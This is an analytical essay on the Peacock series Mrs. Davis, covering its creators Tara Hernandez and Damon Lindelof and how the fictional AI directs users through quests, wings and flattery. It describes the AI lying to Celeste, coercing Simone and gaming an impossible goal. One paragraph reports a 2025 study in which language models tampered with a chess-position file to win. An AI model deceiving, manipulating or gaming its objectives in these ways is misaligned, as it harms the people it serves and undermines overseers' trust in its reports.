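# How Tara Hernandez's Mrs. Davis portrays an all-powerful AI and its users

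## The series, its two creators and the idea behind it

*Mrs. Davis* is an eight-episode American science-fiction comedy drama that the streaming service Peacock released between 20 April and 18 May 2023. Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof created it, and Hernandez was the showrunner. The title character is an artificial intelligence that most of the world has come to rely on, an app that speaks to people through an earpiece and sets them tasks. The heroine is a nun who wants to switch it off.

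Warner Bros. Television produced the series. Peacock released the first four episodes together and the other four weekly. In /Film's *Mrs. Davis Co-Creator Tara Hernandez On Crafting Peacock's Wild New Sci-Fi Series* (2023), Hernandez said that she and Lindelof knew the ending when they pitched the show, and that she would be proud if it were "eight and done". There has been no second season, so those eight episodes contain the whole story of the AI's origin and fate. According to *Mrs. Davis*, an article on the Golden Globes website, a doctoral candidate at MIT built a program to generate the episode titles, which include "A Great Place to Drink to Gain Control of Your Drink", and the production then corrupted the results so that they sounded less human.

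### The premise and the people in it

In the series, war and famine have ended, apparently thanks to Mrs. Davis, though Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI* presents this as the AI's own claim. Sister Simone (Betty Gilpin) lives in a convent outside Reno, Nevada, where she makes jam and rides out to expose crooked magicians. She refuses to use the app. She believes that it killed her father and, according to Russell (2023) in *The Saints and Algorithms of Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof's "Mrs. Davis"*, that it has ruined the world by making people dependent. When others call the AI "she", Simone corrects them to "it". Mrs. Davis goes to great lengths to get her attention, and Simone finally agrees to meet it in a school classroom, where a kindergarten teacher acts as its proxy, a user who repeats its words aloud. The AI wants her to find and destroy the Holy Grail, and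 will delete itself if she succeeds.

Reviewers disagree slightly over who proposes the shutdown. Digital Trends' *Betty Gilpin and Damon Lindelof on their wild new sci-fi show* describes it as the AI's offer, while Russell makes it Simone's express condition. Berman's (2023) version, in *Damon Lindelof's Mrs. Davis Is a Wild Allegory of Faith*, fits both accounts. Mrs. Davis promises to grant Simone a wish, Simone wishes for it to shut down, and to her surprise it accepts.

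The sources also disagree on how many people use the app. Domonoske (2023) says "most of humanity" in *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'*, an interview for the American radio network NPR. The New Republic's *Mrs. Davis Is Weirder Than Anything AI Could Dream Up* says "nearly everyone in the world", and Berman calls people who abstain "incredibly rare". Peacock's *Mrs. Davis* page advertises "billions of users", which could be a minority of the world's eight billion people. The higher estimates fit the plot better, since even Simone's Mother Superior and the pope talk to Mrs. Davis.

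Simone's main companion is Wiley (Jake McDorman), a cowboy from a rich family who has known her since childhood and used to be her boyfriend. He belongs to a resistance movement that wants to bring the AI down, but he has secretly accepted wings, the status award that users see through the app, in exchange for agreeing to die on a set day, called his expiration date.

Simone grew up as Elizabeth Abbott, in a family of magicians. Her father, Monty (David Arquette), performed in Reno and planted her in the audience each night, where she posed as a stranger. He seems to have died during a trick involving acid and a protective diving suit. Her mother, Celeste (Elizabeth Marvel), thinks that Monty faked his death and that Simone helped him hide. Mother and daughter are estranged when the story begins.

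Jay (Andy McQueen) serves falafel in a restaurant that Simone can enter only through prayer. He is Jesus, and she is his wife; the series takes a nun's marriage to Christ literally. Joy (Ashley Romans), the programmer who wrote Mrs. Davis, originally as an app for a restaurant chain, appears only near the end.

### Hernandez, Lindelof and *Mercy House*

Hernandez came to *Mrs. Davis* from network comedy. She told /Film that she spent nine years on *The Big Bang Theory*, a sitcom about physicists, and she also wrote for its spin-off, *Young Sheldon*. The Daily Beast's *Nuns, Nazis, and Magic* counts the nine years across both shows. Lussier, in *How Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez Found the Line With Mrs. Davis*, credits her with almost 200 episodes, a figure that presumably counts episodes she worked on in the two shows' writers' rooms rather than scripts of her own. She told Domonoske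 that she chose nuns because she responds to characters with passion, whether for science, like the physicists, or for the divine, like the nuns. The nuns' commitment was so far outside her experience that she was curious about it.

As *The Big Bang Theory* approached its end, Hernandez wrote a script called *Mercy House*. She told /Film that it reflected how she felt about endings at the time, and that it was "pretty dark, pretty dystopian". Its characters know from birth exactly when they will die. Lindelof recalled to Den of Geek that the date is stamped on the soles of their feet. Families often leave children with early dates at an orphanage, where nuns raise them. Hernandez told The Daily Beast that the script was about how these women found some light and humour, and whether that outlook made sense in such a dark world.

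Nobody has filmed *Mercy House*, but two of its elements, the nuns and the known date of death, are recognisable in *Mrs. Davis*. In the later story, a user agrees to a date of death and the AI rewards them for it.

Lindelof, who had co-created *Lost* and *The Leftovers* and was finishing *Watchmen*, had tired of running shows. He asked for scripts by writers with television experience who might like to run one, and told The Daily Beast he received about 150. *Mercy House* stood out among them because it was funny despite a subject that didn't seem suited to comedy. He also valued Hernandez's training, and told Domonoske that many newcomers want to break television's formula without ever having learned it.

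Hernandez and Lindelof both worked for Warner Bros., which made the introduction easy. Hernandez credits it to Susan Rovner, then an executive at the studio, who read the script and told her she had to meet Lindelof. Hernandez was sitting on a swing on the *Young Sheldon* set when the call about Lindelof came, and she thought it was a joke. Rovner later moved to Peacock and asked for the series as one of her first acts there.

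Broadcasting & Cable's *'Mrs. Davis' Hatched From 'Creative Blind Date'* reports that Lindelof read Hernandez's script "for *Mrs. Davis*" before they met. That can't be right, since the idea of the AI came out of their later conversations.

### A wish for instructions

Hernandez says her first meeting with Lindelof, the day before the pandemic hit, went well but ended without a firm plan. Two weeks into California's 2020 shutdown, they got back in touch and talked by phone while walking their dogs in different neighbourhoods. Lindelof liked her writing but didn't want to make anything so dark during a frightening time, and she agreed. They kept the nuns and a setting she described to /Film as "five minutes in the future".

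The calls kept turning to the worries of that spring: who had found toilet paper, whether it was safe to touch a door handle, and what other people's doctor friends were saying. Hernandez recalled that they craved information and answers, and "craved for someone to tell us what to do".

The AI grew out of that craving. *The creators of 'Mrs. Davis' have a radical idea for AI* (2023), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Hernandez quipped on one of these calls that she wished there were an app that could just tell them what to do. Lindelof replied that he wished for one too but wouldn't trust it, because every app on his phone was there to sell him something. He began to wonder what a benevolent app would look like and what it would take for him to trust it. He told Vulture much the same story, in remarks quoted by Golden Globes. He again credits Hernandez with the wish, and adds that within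 half an hour they had their conflict, which was that the nun should fight this app because it "would ultimately replace God". Hernandez says "we" throughout her account to Den of Geek, in which they asked what if they had an AI that could "guide us through this very confusing time in our lives".

The Daily Beast reports that the premise came partly from a similar thought Lindelof had in lockdown, that it would be nice to put all these questions to an AI and get a definitive answer. This is the reporter's paraphrase. In the quotation that follows, Lindelof makes a different point, that an algorithm with all the data could have told people they didn't need to disinfect their groceries, but would have missed that the ritual made them feel safe when they were powerless.

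Hernandez has the better claim to the wish, since Lindelof credits her with it when he could have claimed it himself. Both may well have had the thought, as a great many people did that spring. The suspicion of the app is easier to trace to Lindelof. It is unclear from his account which of them first proposed setting the nun against the app.

Culturess' *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof use Mrs. Davis to question human connection* (2023) reports that Hernandez also tied the concept to isolation, describing how people shut in their homes could reach each other by phone and still feel cut off. She told Broadcasting & Cable about a "collective fear of technology" alongside a need for entertainment and uplift, and said she had wondered whether the technology people were addicted to could be what brought them joy. Neither remark treats the AI as simply a villain. Hernandez had wanted something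 like it herself, at least during a phone call, and had looked for the same comfort it gives its users.

Hernandez told Lussier that everyone had grown up with films that used names like HAL and Skynet, which signal a terrifying machine, and that "Mrs. Davis" gave the show an identity early on. The real Mrs. Davis taught Hernandez in first and second grade. In *If That App Existed, It Would Replace God*, the Vulture article, which survives in an unofficial online copy, Hernandez remembers her as a powerful woman who would also take a child aside and whisper something nurturing. Lindelof told Broadcasting & Cable that he liked the name because it sounded like someone who hugs you when you cry and can also be stern.

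### Before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and when *Mrs. Davis* premiered in April 2023, much of the press coverage mentioned it. But the phone calls took place in the spring of 2020, and filming was already under way in August 2022. Hernandez told the Los Angeles Times that she and Lindelof had been anxious "that we could get to this place". She doubted that they had predicted it would happen by the month of their premiere, "but it certainly felt possible".

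Lindelof recalled that the worrying headlines during development were about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data for political campaigns. Gilpin told Digital Trends that she interviewed three nuns to prepare for her role but never asked what they thought about AI, because it was not much of a topic about a year before the premiere. So Mrs. Davis owes more to the phone assistant and the social media feed than to the chatbot, even though it converses like one.

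### Who said what

Most of what Hernandez has said about the series comes from joint interviews with Lindelof, though /Film spoke to each of them separately. In the joint interviews, the two finish each other's jokes, and reporters often summarise what "the creators" think. Publications can also differ on which of them said something. Golden Globes attributes to Lindelof the remark that their early questions about the virus "all felt like hearsay and speculation", but in the copy of the Vulture article from which it took the line, the speaker is Hernandez.

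Lindelof's fame also encourages reviewers to credit the show to him. Berman's review names only him in its headline and suggests that this may be the most typical Damon Lindelof show of his career. But Hernandez told /Film that the show was closer to the stories she had always wanted to tell than anything else she had worked on. She also said that she had stopped watching *The Leftovers* because it was too close to her own writing and she was afraid of copying it. If their writing was already that similar, some of what reviewers recognise as Lindelof's may have come from her.

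The script credits don't settle the matter either. Hernandez and Lindelof share the credit for the first episode and for the teleplay of the last. Hernandez wrote the second with Jason Lew, Lindelof wrote the third with Alberto Roldán, and other members of the writers' room wrote the remaining four. Lindelof told Lussier that Hernandez had built a room of eight or nine people who were not there to rubber-stamp the creators' ideas. Hernandez told The Daily Beast that the collaboration was like a game in which each player writes a page, passes it on, and gets it back to find that somebody has added Nazis. A scene is therefore weak evidence of what Hernandez herself meant, and Lindelof's remarks about the AI are evidence of his own view, which she may not share.

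## How Mrs. Davis directs and rewards its users

Mrs. Davis talks to its users through a Bluetooth earpiece. In the first episode, a ship rescues Arthur Schrodinger, a scientist who has spent ten years on a desert island and has never heard of the AI. A crew member tells him about it and offers him an earbud so that he can ask it anything.

The AI also asks its users to perform tasks. Some are errands, as when two little girls in a restaurant give Simone directions to a meeting. Others are quests, and a user on a quest may see only a small part of the plan. To break up Simone's convent, for instance, Mrs. Davis has users put up a fake shaved-ice stand as a trap for the nuns, and the convent's jam explodes.

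Users hope their quests will earn them wings. SlashFilm's *Get Wings Or Die Trying* mentions acts of kindness as another way to earn them, but notes that many quests are closer to schemes that use people as pawns. According to Primetimer's *Peacock's Mrs. Davis Tries to Zany Up Our Boring Dystopia*, the AI first lulls users with validation, then gets them to do its bidding by "pre-motivating" them, a word the characters use as if everyone knew it.

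### Proxies and the unheard voice

Simone refuses to wear an earpiece, so Mrs. Davis has to reach her through other people. They first really talk in the kindergarten classroom, where the teacher (Kim Hawthorne) says "I" on the AI's behalf. According to TV Obsessive's *Mrs. Davis S1E1 Recap and Analysis* (2023), the teacher assures Simone that nobody else alive could do what Mrs. Davis is about to ask of her. The teacher gives her a queen of hearts, the card Simone used to catch as a child in her parents' act, and cheerfully admits that Mrs. Davis wrecked Simone's life to get her into the room. After they agree on the Grail and the shutdown, the teacher shakes Simone's hand on behalf of the app, which could not do so itself.

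Proxies repeat even the AI's mistakes. In the second episode the proxy is Tina, who used to pose as Simone's mother in the audience of the magic show. When Simone's real mother is mentioned, Tina recites "Redirect, 1042, Sandy Springs", which TV Obsessive took for a glitch in Mrs. Davis. Another proxy, a cheerful Englishwoman on a train, growls a stray line in a voice unlike her own, and TV Obsessive doubted that she was still just repeating what she heard. Simone herself picks her real mother, Celeste, as the last proxy.

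The audience never hears Mrs. Davis, and Hernandez and Lindelof gave Domonoske different accounts of its voice. Hernandez believes that the AI approaches each user individually, much as people can give Siri a British accent, and "presents as the voice that you personally need to hear". It can make every user feel like the chosen one. Lindelof didn't want to know what it sounds like. He was thinking of how Moses comes down in the Bible and reports what God has told him to do, and he thought this was "a much cooler way" to present an AI.

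The two answers are compatible, but Lindelof's is about storytelling, while Hernandez's is about how the AI wins people over. The AI's regional names fit her view. It is called Mum in Britain, Madonna in Italy and Mamá in Spain, according to Den of Geek, though users may have come up with those names.

Lindelof also told Domonoske that he was as guilty as any writer of telling heroes that destiny had picked them, like Neo or Harry Potter. He said he and Hernandez found it funny to have an AI tell everyone this. JQ (Chris Diamantopoulos), Wiley's ally in the resistance, warns Simone that Mrs. Davis has "Chosen-Oned" her as well as a professor of antiquities, an expert in world religions and a priest who has lost his faith. But the flattery turns out to be true for Simone. In the seventh episode, the Virgin Mary tells her that her love for Jay makes her the only person who can destroy the Grail.

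### Wings

A user's wings are visible only through a phone, which shows a white pair on the screen when its camera is pointed at someone who has earned them. Simone, who doesn't use the app, travels with Wiley from Nevada to a festival in Scotland before another man there tells her that Wiley has wings. She has already compared wings to a blue tick on Twitter and a black American Express card. The comparisons are useful because a tick or a card would give its owner little status if everybody had one or nobody could see it.

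Most of what viewers learn about the scarcity of wings comes from a presentation that JQ gives Simone in the second episode. SlashFilm quotes him explaining that Mrs. Davis first convinces users they need wings "to be happy, to be respected, to be seen", then makes wings almost impossible to get. JQ describes people who have completed 1,000 quests and still have none.

Those people can take a shortcut called an expiration date. They get their wings at once, along with a tattooed barcode showing the day they must report to one of the AI's pyramid-shaped centres. JQ believes they die there, probably by incineration, although some get "a nice chunk of time" first. The terms "wings" and "expiration date" both have a comic origin in the restaurant chain for which Joy wrote the app.

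JQ is trying to win Simone over, and he gets important things wrong. The Grail is real and the AI wants it destroyed, but he tells her that the Grail is "pretend" and that the quest is a test to find people Mrs. Davis can trust to look after its servers. His claim that Mrs. Davis keeps wings scarce on purpose is more plausible, though it remains his theory. Wings do seem hard to earn, since users would hardly promise their lives for something they could get with a few weeks of errands.

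### Wiley's expiration date

Wiley wants wings because he cares how people see him. On his 25th birthday, in 2016, he learned that his childhood rodeo career was a sham. He set out to ride a notoriously dangerous bull to prove he was a real cowboy, but backed out. Simone left him the same day, and he assumed she thought him a coward. In fact, she had met Jay while praying for Wiley's safety. When she confronts him in the third episode, he tells her he took an expiration date to make people look at him and see that he mattered.

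Wiley turns himself in at the end of the seventh episode. In *Mrs. Davis' Jake McDorman on Finding Real Drama in a 'Hyper-Real' Finale*, McDorman, who plays him, told Connolly that he saw this as Wiley's first heroic decision, because for once Wiley stops running from what he has done. In the finale, a "transition assistant" named Dani leads Wiley through the Pyramid Facility. He keeps saying that it is all a bluff and that he is on a soundstage, while Dani keeps insisting that he will die that day.

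The machine awaiting him is a roller coaster. Dani promises him a "pain-free and euphoric death", and The Cinemaholic's *Mrs Davis Season 1 Finale Recap* explains that above a critical speed the ride will cut off the oxygen to his brain. Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Ending Explained* traces the ride to the Euthanasia Coaster, which Julijonas Urbonas designed in 2010 as a doctoral candidate at the Royal College of Art in London. Urbonas's hypothetical ride has a 1,600-foot first hill and seven loops, each smaller than the last. Owen Harris, who directed the episode, didn't know whether the writers thought of a lethal roller coaster before or after they came across Urbonas's design.

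Wiley takes the ride and survives. The expiration date was a ruse to bring him so close to death that he would see his life was worth something. He had guessed as much, but McDorman thinks he no longer believed it by the time he sat down. This mattered to McDorman because Wiley's surrender would be much less brave if he knew he was safe. The AI's scheme also depends on Wiley not knowing, since the ride could hardly change the mind of someone who knew it was harmless. Harris told TVLine's *Mrs. Davis Director Breaks Down That Finale Reveal* (2023) that the roller coaster becomes a "psychological hurdle" and that Wiley is rewarded for sticking to his decision. Wiley leaves without the cowboy boots he had been trying to deserve since 2016.

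So JQ was wrong about what would happen to Wiley. The series is less clear about everyone else. McDorman told Connolly that incineration is "clearly not exactly what's going on", but that the season never reconciles the resistance's belief with what Wiley finds. The building has staff and its own procedures, which suggests that Mrs. Davis gives other people the same treatment. If they all walk out alive, though, it is odd that none has told the resistance, and the finale doesn't explain how the secret has lasted.

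### Quests made of familiar stories

JQ mocks the hunt for the Holy Grail as the ultimate cliché, and the writers agreed with him. Lindelof told Domonoske that an algorithm built to give people what they want will fall back on the stories they already know, so its quests follow well-worn plots.

Hernandez told The Daily Beast that the writers kept a list of "Grail expectations", the things people expect from a Grail adventure. Hers included Nazis, swashbuckling and a sword, as in Indiana Jones, and the writers set out to supply them. "It's OK to feel like these are tropes," she said. "We're dealing with an algorithm."

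This explains the Grail quest better than the rest of the plot, because Mrs. Davis isn't behind every cliché. The series opens with Templar nuns fighting off soldiers in medieval Paris, a scene that turns out to be a commercial for trainers, intended for the Super Bowl. Hernandez told Lussier that she expected this revelation to send viewers back to the first episode. The resistance is behind the cartoonish Germans who chase Simone. In both cases, someone in the story made up the cliché to sell something. The series offers no such explanation for the whale that swallows Simone.

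The writers also used a real algorithm to title the episodes. Weiss reports in *'Mrs. Davis' writers created their own AI algorithm* that it was "rudimentary" and apparently named itself Larry Bel-Air. In remarks quoted by Looper, Lindelof said that they had to keep any appropriate title it produced, and that it struggled to grasp what a title was. That is hard to reconcile with the Golden Globes account, in which the production corrupted the results to make them sound less human. Perhaps they tampered with the program first and then accepted the titles it produced.

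The seventh episode's title, "Great Gatsby 2001: A Space Odyssey", joins two famous titles, which is close to what Lindelof says an algorithm would do with a story. The second episode's title, "Zwei Sie Piel mit Seitung Sie Wirtschaftung", is mock German. TV Obsessive put it through Google Translate and got "two you play with side you economy".

If every plot point is a knowing cliché, Primetimer's critic asked, "does any of it matter?" The characters have a similar problem. In the fourth episode, Wiley shares a cell with a man who says he is the pope, and each wrongly accuses the other of being a plant, because everything that happens to them looks like another of the AI's plot twists.

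Hernandez told Domonoske that she and Lindelof knew where they would lose people, and that they went past that point and winked at themselves for it. She said that one exploding head is enough, that a second makes viewers wonder whether the writers have noticed, and that the third is the show's "sweet spot". Lindelof told The Daily Beast that the characters themselves must not wink, and that absurdity works as long as someone in the story, preferably the hero, is as frustrated by it as the audience.

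The heroine's exasperation keeps the jokes under control, but it doesn't by itself give the viewer a reason to care what happens. Wiley's ride answers the critic better, because his decision to face the danger is real, even though Mrs. Davis staged it, and the decision changes him.

### Who staged what

Much of the plot is staged, so it is easy to credit Mrs. Davis with scenes that other people set up. In the first episode, a gang of Germans kidnaps Simone, then chases her and Wiley with a giant butterfly net when he carries her off on a motorcycle. In the second, the resistance hauls two of the Germans up to a rooftop, where JQ appears to drop one over the edge by accident. The other, terrified, confesses that they are only users playing a part for Mrs. Davis to earn wings.

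The confession is false. TV Obsessive recounts that, by the end of the episode, we learn the falling man landed safely in a rig and the ambulance was the resistance's van. Signal Horizon's *Mrs. Davis Episode 2 Zwei Sie Piel mit Seitung Sie Wirtschaftung Review* likewise concludes that Wiley was behind the Germans and used them to win Simone over. Lindelof confirmed this to Lussier, joking that the resistance must really like *The Big Lebowski*. SlashFilm seems to count the kidnapping among the AI's own feats, an understandable mistake. The trick fools Simone because real users routinely do this sort of thing.

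Wiley sets off what he believes is a harmless fake bomb, and Simone's horse appears to blow up, surprising both him and the resistance. In the finale, he brings the horse back to her alive at Mrs. Davis's request. The AI had most likely arranged the disappearance through a user nobody in the resistance noticed.

Other displays of power are certainly Mrs. Davis's own. In the second episode, an old man is looking for a piano that belonged to his late wife. Mrs. Davis has every 1948 Wurlitzer it can locate brought to a field in the desert, including his wife's. In *Jesus?! 'Mrs. Davis' creators Tara Hernandez & Damon Lindelof unpack that holy reveal*, Hernandez, who co-wrote the episode, told Bennett that the scene was there "to demonstrate her power in the world", and that the algorithm had in effect given people a miracle. Signal Horizon complains that many other people must now be missing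 their pianos.

The AI's willing helpers include powerful people such as the prime minister of Spain, who comes to a harbour in the seventh episode to free Wiley, whom Simone has handcuffed to a bench, and bring him an offer. The Cinemaholic's *Mrs. Davis Episode 7 Recap and Ending Explained* reports that Mrs. Davis has known about the resistance all along, says the resistance matters to the AI's own survival, and wants Wiley to expand it. He doesn't believe the part about survival, but he sees that the AI will always be a step ahead. He destroys the resistance's headquarters so that his friends won't waste their lives there, while Mrs. Davis stays online. McDorman told Connolly that even the lives of the AI's opponents were "still centered around Mrs. Davis".

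### Why users comply

Most users do what Mrs. Davis asks because they get something out of it. Wings bring status, and a quest gives people a purpose, even when the task is dull. Connolly's *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings* describes one in which people pedal an exercise bike in shifts to turn a windmill. Users also get the attention of a voice that seems made for them. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, Gilpin says that an AI that tells people what they want to hear puts them in "a feedback loop of validation". Celeste, who is sure that Simone helped Monty fake his death, asks Mrs. Davis whether it is true. Mrs. Davis knows it isn't but says yes, because Celeste won't believe anything else.

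Mrs. Davis doesn't need threats to direct its users, although a user who trades his life for wings is hardly choosing freely if JQ is right that the AI taught him to want them. The open coercion in the series is aimed mainly at Simone, who doesn't use the app. To get a conversation with her, Mrs. Davis ruins her convent's business, has the convent sold and scatters the nuns. It calls this a "classic force", a magician's term for making people pick a particular card while they think they are choosing freely. TV Obsessive objects that the term doesn't fit, because Simone knows the whole time that Mrs. Davis is pushing her. Hernandez wanted the AI to have this coercive side. She told Rotten Tomatoes that its namesake, her old teacher, offered structure and care but was also there "to drop the hammer if we were stepping out of line".

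## How a rejected restaurant app became Mrs. Davis

The finale opens in 2013, ten years before the main story, with Joy pitching an app to a company's executives. Connolly quotes her asking them to imagine technology that "actually helped us instead of harming us". In another part of the pitch, quoted in Popsugar's *Mrs. Davis's Absolutely Bonkers Ending, Explained*, Joy promises a more compassionate world by "incentivizing acts of service". According to The Cinemaholic's *Who Made Mrs Davis?*, her program would gather data from its users, work out what each of them wanted, and set them quests to match. Mrs. Davis later does much the same to most of humanity.

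The client isn't named in the scene. Viewers learn only when Simone meets Joy in the present that the executives worked for Buffalo Wild Wings, an American chain of sports bars known for its chicken wings.

The company turned Joy down because, according to Den of Geek, it had wanted a simple app for its customers and hers was far more than that. Accounts differ on how she came to work on an app for the chain. Looper's *The Ending Of Mrs. Davis Explained* says the chain hired her to design one, while Popsugar says she chose the chain because she thought a major brand would be the easiest way to spread her invention around the world. Popsugar's version better explains why she was free to give the code away afterwards, since a company that had paid for it would probably have owned it.

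Joy removed all references to Buffalo Wild Wings and released the rest as open source, so anyone could copy and change the code. It caught on quickly and went well beyond what she had expected. What happened over the next few years is unclear. Den of Geek presumes that other programmers tweaked the code, and can say only that it "somehow" got into everyone's phones. The plot involves a single Mrs. Davis, although open-source programs often split into rival versions.

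### 1042 Electric Avenue

Simone has been hearing part of Joy's address since the second episode. When the conversation turns to mothers, the proxy breaks off and recites the number 1042, sometimes with the words "Sandy Springs". She gets the street name much later, when she washes ashore with the Grail and a crowd of users on the beach sings Eddy Grant's "Electric Avenue" at her. According to High on Films, 1042 Electric Avenue is in a neighbourhood that was known as Sandy Springs in the 1970s. Because the glitch always came with the word "mother", Simone reasons that she will find the AI's mother, the person who wrote it, at that address.

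Simone turns up in the middle of a family birthday party. In *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show*, Johnston (2023) points out how full of life the house is and enjoys the pun when Simone says at the door that she is looking for Joy.

Simone comes to believe that Mrs. Davis sent her there because, in some strange way, it wanted to go home. Joy disagrees. As Collins (2023) paraphrases her in *"Mrs. Davis" thoughts, Season One, Episode Eight*, she replies that Mrs. Davis is an "it", not a "she", and that algorithms have subroutines and coders, not a subconscious and a mother like people. Simone herself had corrected everybody else to "it" in the first episode. Joy doesn't entirely convince Simone, who later tells Mrs. Davis that deep down it had always wanted her to learn where it came from.

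Simone has a point. A stray piece of old code could make a proxy recite an address, but a beach full of people would only start singing the missing street name if Mrs. Davis told them to. So Mrs. Davis did want Simone to find the house, whether or not it feels anything like homesickness. Lindelof is also more open than Joy to the idea that it has feelings. He told Domonoske that he and Hernandez had wondered whether an AI might want the same thing as humans, "to be seen and to be loved".

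### What the code kept

Joy removed the restaurant's brand from the app but left the workings of its loyalty scheme. The wings that users long for were originally chicken wings. The expiration dates, on which users agree to die, come from coupons, and so, according to Looper, do the barcodes tattooed on people like Wiley. Mrs. Davis also gives everyone free birthday gifts, which Connolly traces to the same scheme.

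Buffalo Wild Wings let the writers read its employee handbook, and they filled the scripts with references to it that make no sense until the finale. They also wanted to include blue cheese, the usual dip for wings, but decided it would reveal the connection too early.

The leftover that matters most to the plot is the line "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail," from page one of the fictional handbook Joy had to load into the app. The Cinemaholic and Looper credit the phrase to Joy herself, but Den of Geek, Popsugar and Johnston place it in the company's manual. The source affects who is to blame, because if Joy wrote the line, she gave her own goal a careless label, but if it came from the handbook, Mrs. Davis has spent a decade obeying a slogan that nobody at the company meant literally. The line presumably survived Joy's clean-up because it doesn't mention the company's name.

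The writers seem to have come up with the line before they had a handbook to take it from. Lindelof told Connolly that they thought of putting the line in the code as soon as they knew there would be a Grail quest. They then looked for a company to go with it, and as sports fans they kept seeing Buffalo Wild Wings ads during games.

### Joy's guess about the Grail

Joy thinks the code realised that complete satisfaction was impossible and is now "gaming for that by taking your holy bowl out of the equation" (quoted in Johnston).

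The handbook gives Mrs. Davis the goal of satisfying every customer and calls that goal the Holy Grail. Mrs. Davis can't reach it because some people, most obviously Simone, will never be satisfied with the app. But the Holy Grail is also an object. Mrs. Davis confuses the two and infers that if somebody destroys the object, the goal will also disappear.

Mrs. Davis plans to destroy the Grail because it has misunderstood a figure of speech and is also trying to get out of an impossible job. A company's Holy Grail is something it hopes to get, so a machine that only took the slogan literally would want to find the Grail and keep it. Mrs. Davis has a reason to destroy the Grail only after concluding that it can't satisfy everyone.

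All of this is a guess by Joy, who gave the code away years earlier. Johnston and Popsugar present it as a guess, while TVLine and SYFY WIRE's *The Buffalo Wild Wings Connection Explained in Mrs. Davis* report it as fact. It also doesn't explain why Mrs. Davis, which agrees to delete itself once the Grail is gone, would need the Grail destroyed first. Perhaps deletion is simply what Simone asked for in return. Still, Joy's explanation is the best available. The Virgin Mary gives Simone a much better reason to destroy the Grail, that it keeps Jay trapped between life and death, but nothing suggests that the AI shares this reason.

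"This is so dumb," Simone tells Joy, who agrees that algorithms are "super dumb". The goal is certainly dumb, but the pursuit of it isn't, because Mrs. Davis is right that the Grail exists and, as Looper notes, that Simone is the person who can destroy it.

Real AI systems also sometimes satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its purpose. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against a strong chess engine, and some of the models tampered with the file that stored the position instead of outplaying the engine. Hernandez does not make this comparison, and the models were exploiting a loophole, not misunderstanding a figure of speech.

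### The company behind the curtain

Hernandez told SYFY WIRE that she and Lindelof found it funny for the "wizard behind the curtain" to be "this corporate entity" rather than a powerful figure like Max Headroom, the supposedly computer-generated television host of the 1980s. They liked the sound of Buffalo Wild Wings and for a long time used the name as their "working placeholder", but they tried others because they never thought the company would let them use it.

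They had reason to be doubtful. Lindelof told Connolly that they couldn't get permission to use their first choice of trainers in the fake Super Bowl commercial and had to use British Knights. He also said they were more nervous meeting the restaurant chain than pitching the series.

The chain agreed, and according to SYFY WIRE this was not product placement. *Should We Be Scared of Buffalo Wild Wings?*, which survives in an anonymous online copy, quotes a statement from the chain's chief marketing officer. According to the statement, Lindelof told the company's publicity team that the show would work only with the chain on board, and Warner Bros. shared all the scripts before filming. That doesn't sound like a placeholder the writers were ready to replace. Owen Harris, who directed the finale, says in Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Director Discusses the Finale's Roller Coaster Ending* that the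 chain was "very much baked into their original idea". Hernandez is most likely describing an early stage, and the joke had probably become too important to lose by the time they asked for permission.

Lindelof explained the joke to Connolly by saying that algorithms "are always generated by corporations in order to sell us something", so the origin of Mrs. Davis had to involve selling something, preferably something silly. He had voiced the same suspicion about algorithms to Hernandez on the phone in 2020.

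The plot doesn't support him very well. Buffalo Wild Wings didn't write Mrs. Davis, didn't want it and doesn't run it. When Simone looks for who is behind it, she finds Joy, a programmer the corporation had turned away, at a birthday party. Joy set out to help people, and if Popsugar is right about her motives, she was using the chain to reach the public at least as much as it was using her to reach customers. Two of Lindelof's collaborators simplify the story in the same direction and leave Joy out. Gilpin described Mrs. Davis to Connolly as "a robot puppy created by a chicken wings company", and Harris told TVLine that it was "developed just to sell Buffalo Wild Wings".

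The plot would fit a more modest version of the claim, in which the company still influences Mrs. Davis, but only through its employee handbook. To get her app in front of the public, Joy had to build it around a company's rewards and slogan, and these stayed in the code after the company was no longer involved. Mrs. Davis doesn't sell chicken, but it still treats people as customers to be kept happy, which Simone later decides is not the same as caring about them. On this reading, Hernandez's joke works better than Lindelof's generalisation.

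The real Buffalo Wild Wings app gives Lindelof's view some support. *Should We Be Scared of Buffalo Wild Wings?* describes trying the app around the time of the finale. Customers could earn points towards wings by answering trivia questions or betting on sport, but not through acts of service. The chain's website displayed a *Mrs. Davis* poster with an offer of six boneless wings for a dollar with any burger.

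### Lindelof on stupid machines

Joy's line about algorithms is close to Lindelof's opinion. Shortly before the premiere on 20 April 2023, he told Johnston, in *Mrs. Davis Has Something Important to Say About the Dangers of AI*, that people don't understand that AI "even now" is "really stupid". He said someone could build an AI that was very good at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the bar exam or surgery, but it still wouldn't be intelligent. Collins welcomed the same message in the finale and called AIs "moronic computer programs" that copy Wikipedia and draw people with 17 fingers.

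In the same article, Hernandez instead spoke of "this powerful device at our fingertips" and said people had to be careful how they used it, including against each other.

By December 2026, general-purpose AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved famous open problems in mathematics. They no longer fit Lindelof's description of machines as clever at one task and stupid at everything else. Mrs. Davis never fitted it either, since it can run a convent out of business, stage a man's death and track down a field of pianos. Its one great blunder is misunderstanding a phrase that even the chatbots of 2023 could have explained.

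## Whether Mrs. Davis does good, and why Simone switches it off

In the finale, Simone has to see that an AI with a foolish goal can still do some good while pursuing it. She can't destroy the Grail if she drinks from it for a selfish reason, and Connolly counts hatred of Mrs. Davis as selfish. So she must find something to like in the app before she can have her wish to switch it off.

### The case for keeping it

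Simone's Mother Superior (Margo Martindale), who believes in both Jesus and Mrs. Davis, helps her do that. Primetimer's *Mrs. Davis, Beau Is Afraid, and the Year of Controlling Mothers* lists kindnesses the Mother Superior credits to the AI, such as string quartets outside widowers' windows and bedtime stories whispered to anxious people. The Mother Superior admits that some users care only about wings, but she thinks the wings remind people that "any one of us can take flight".

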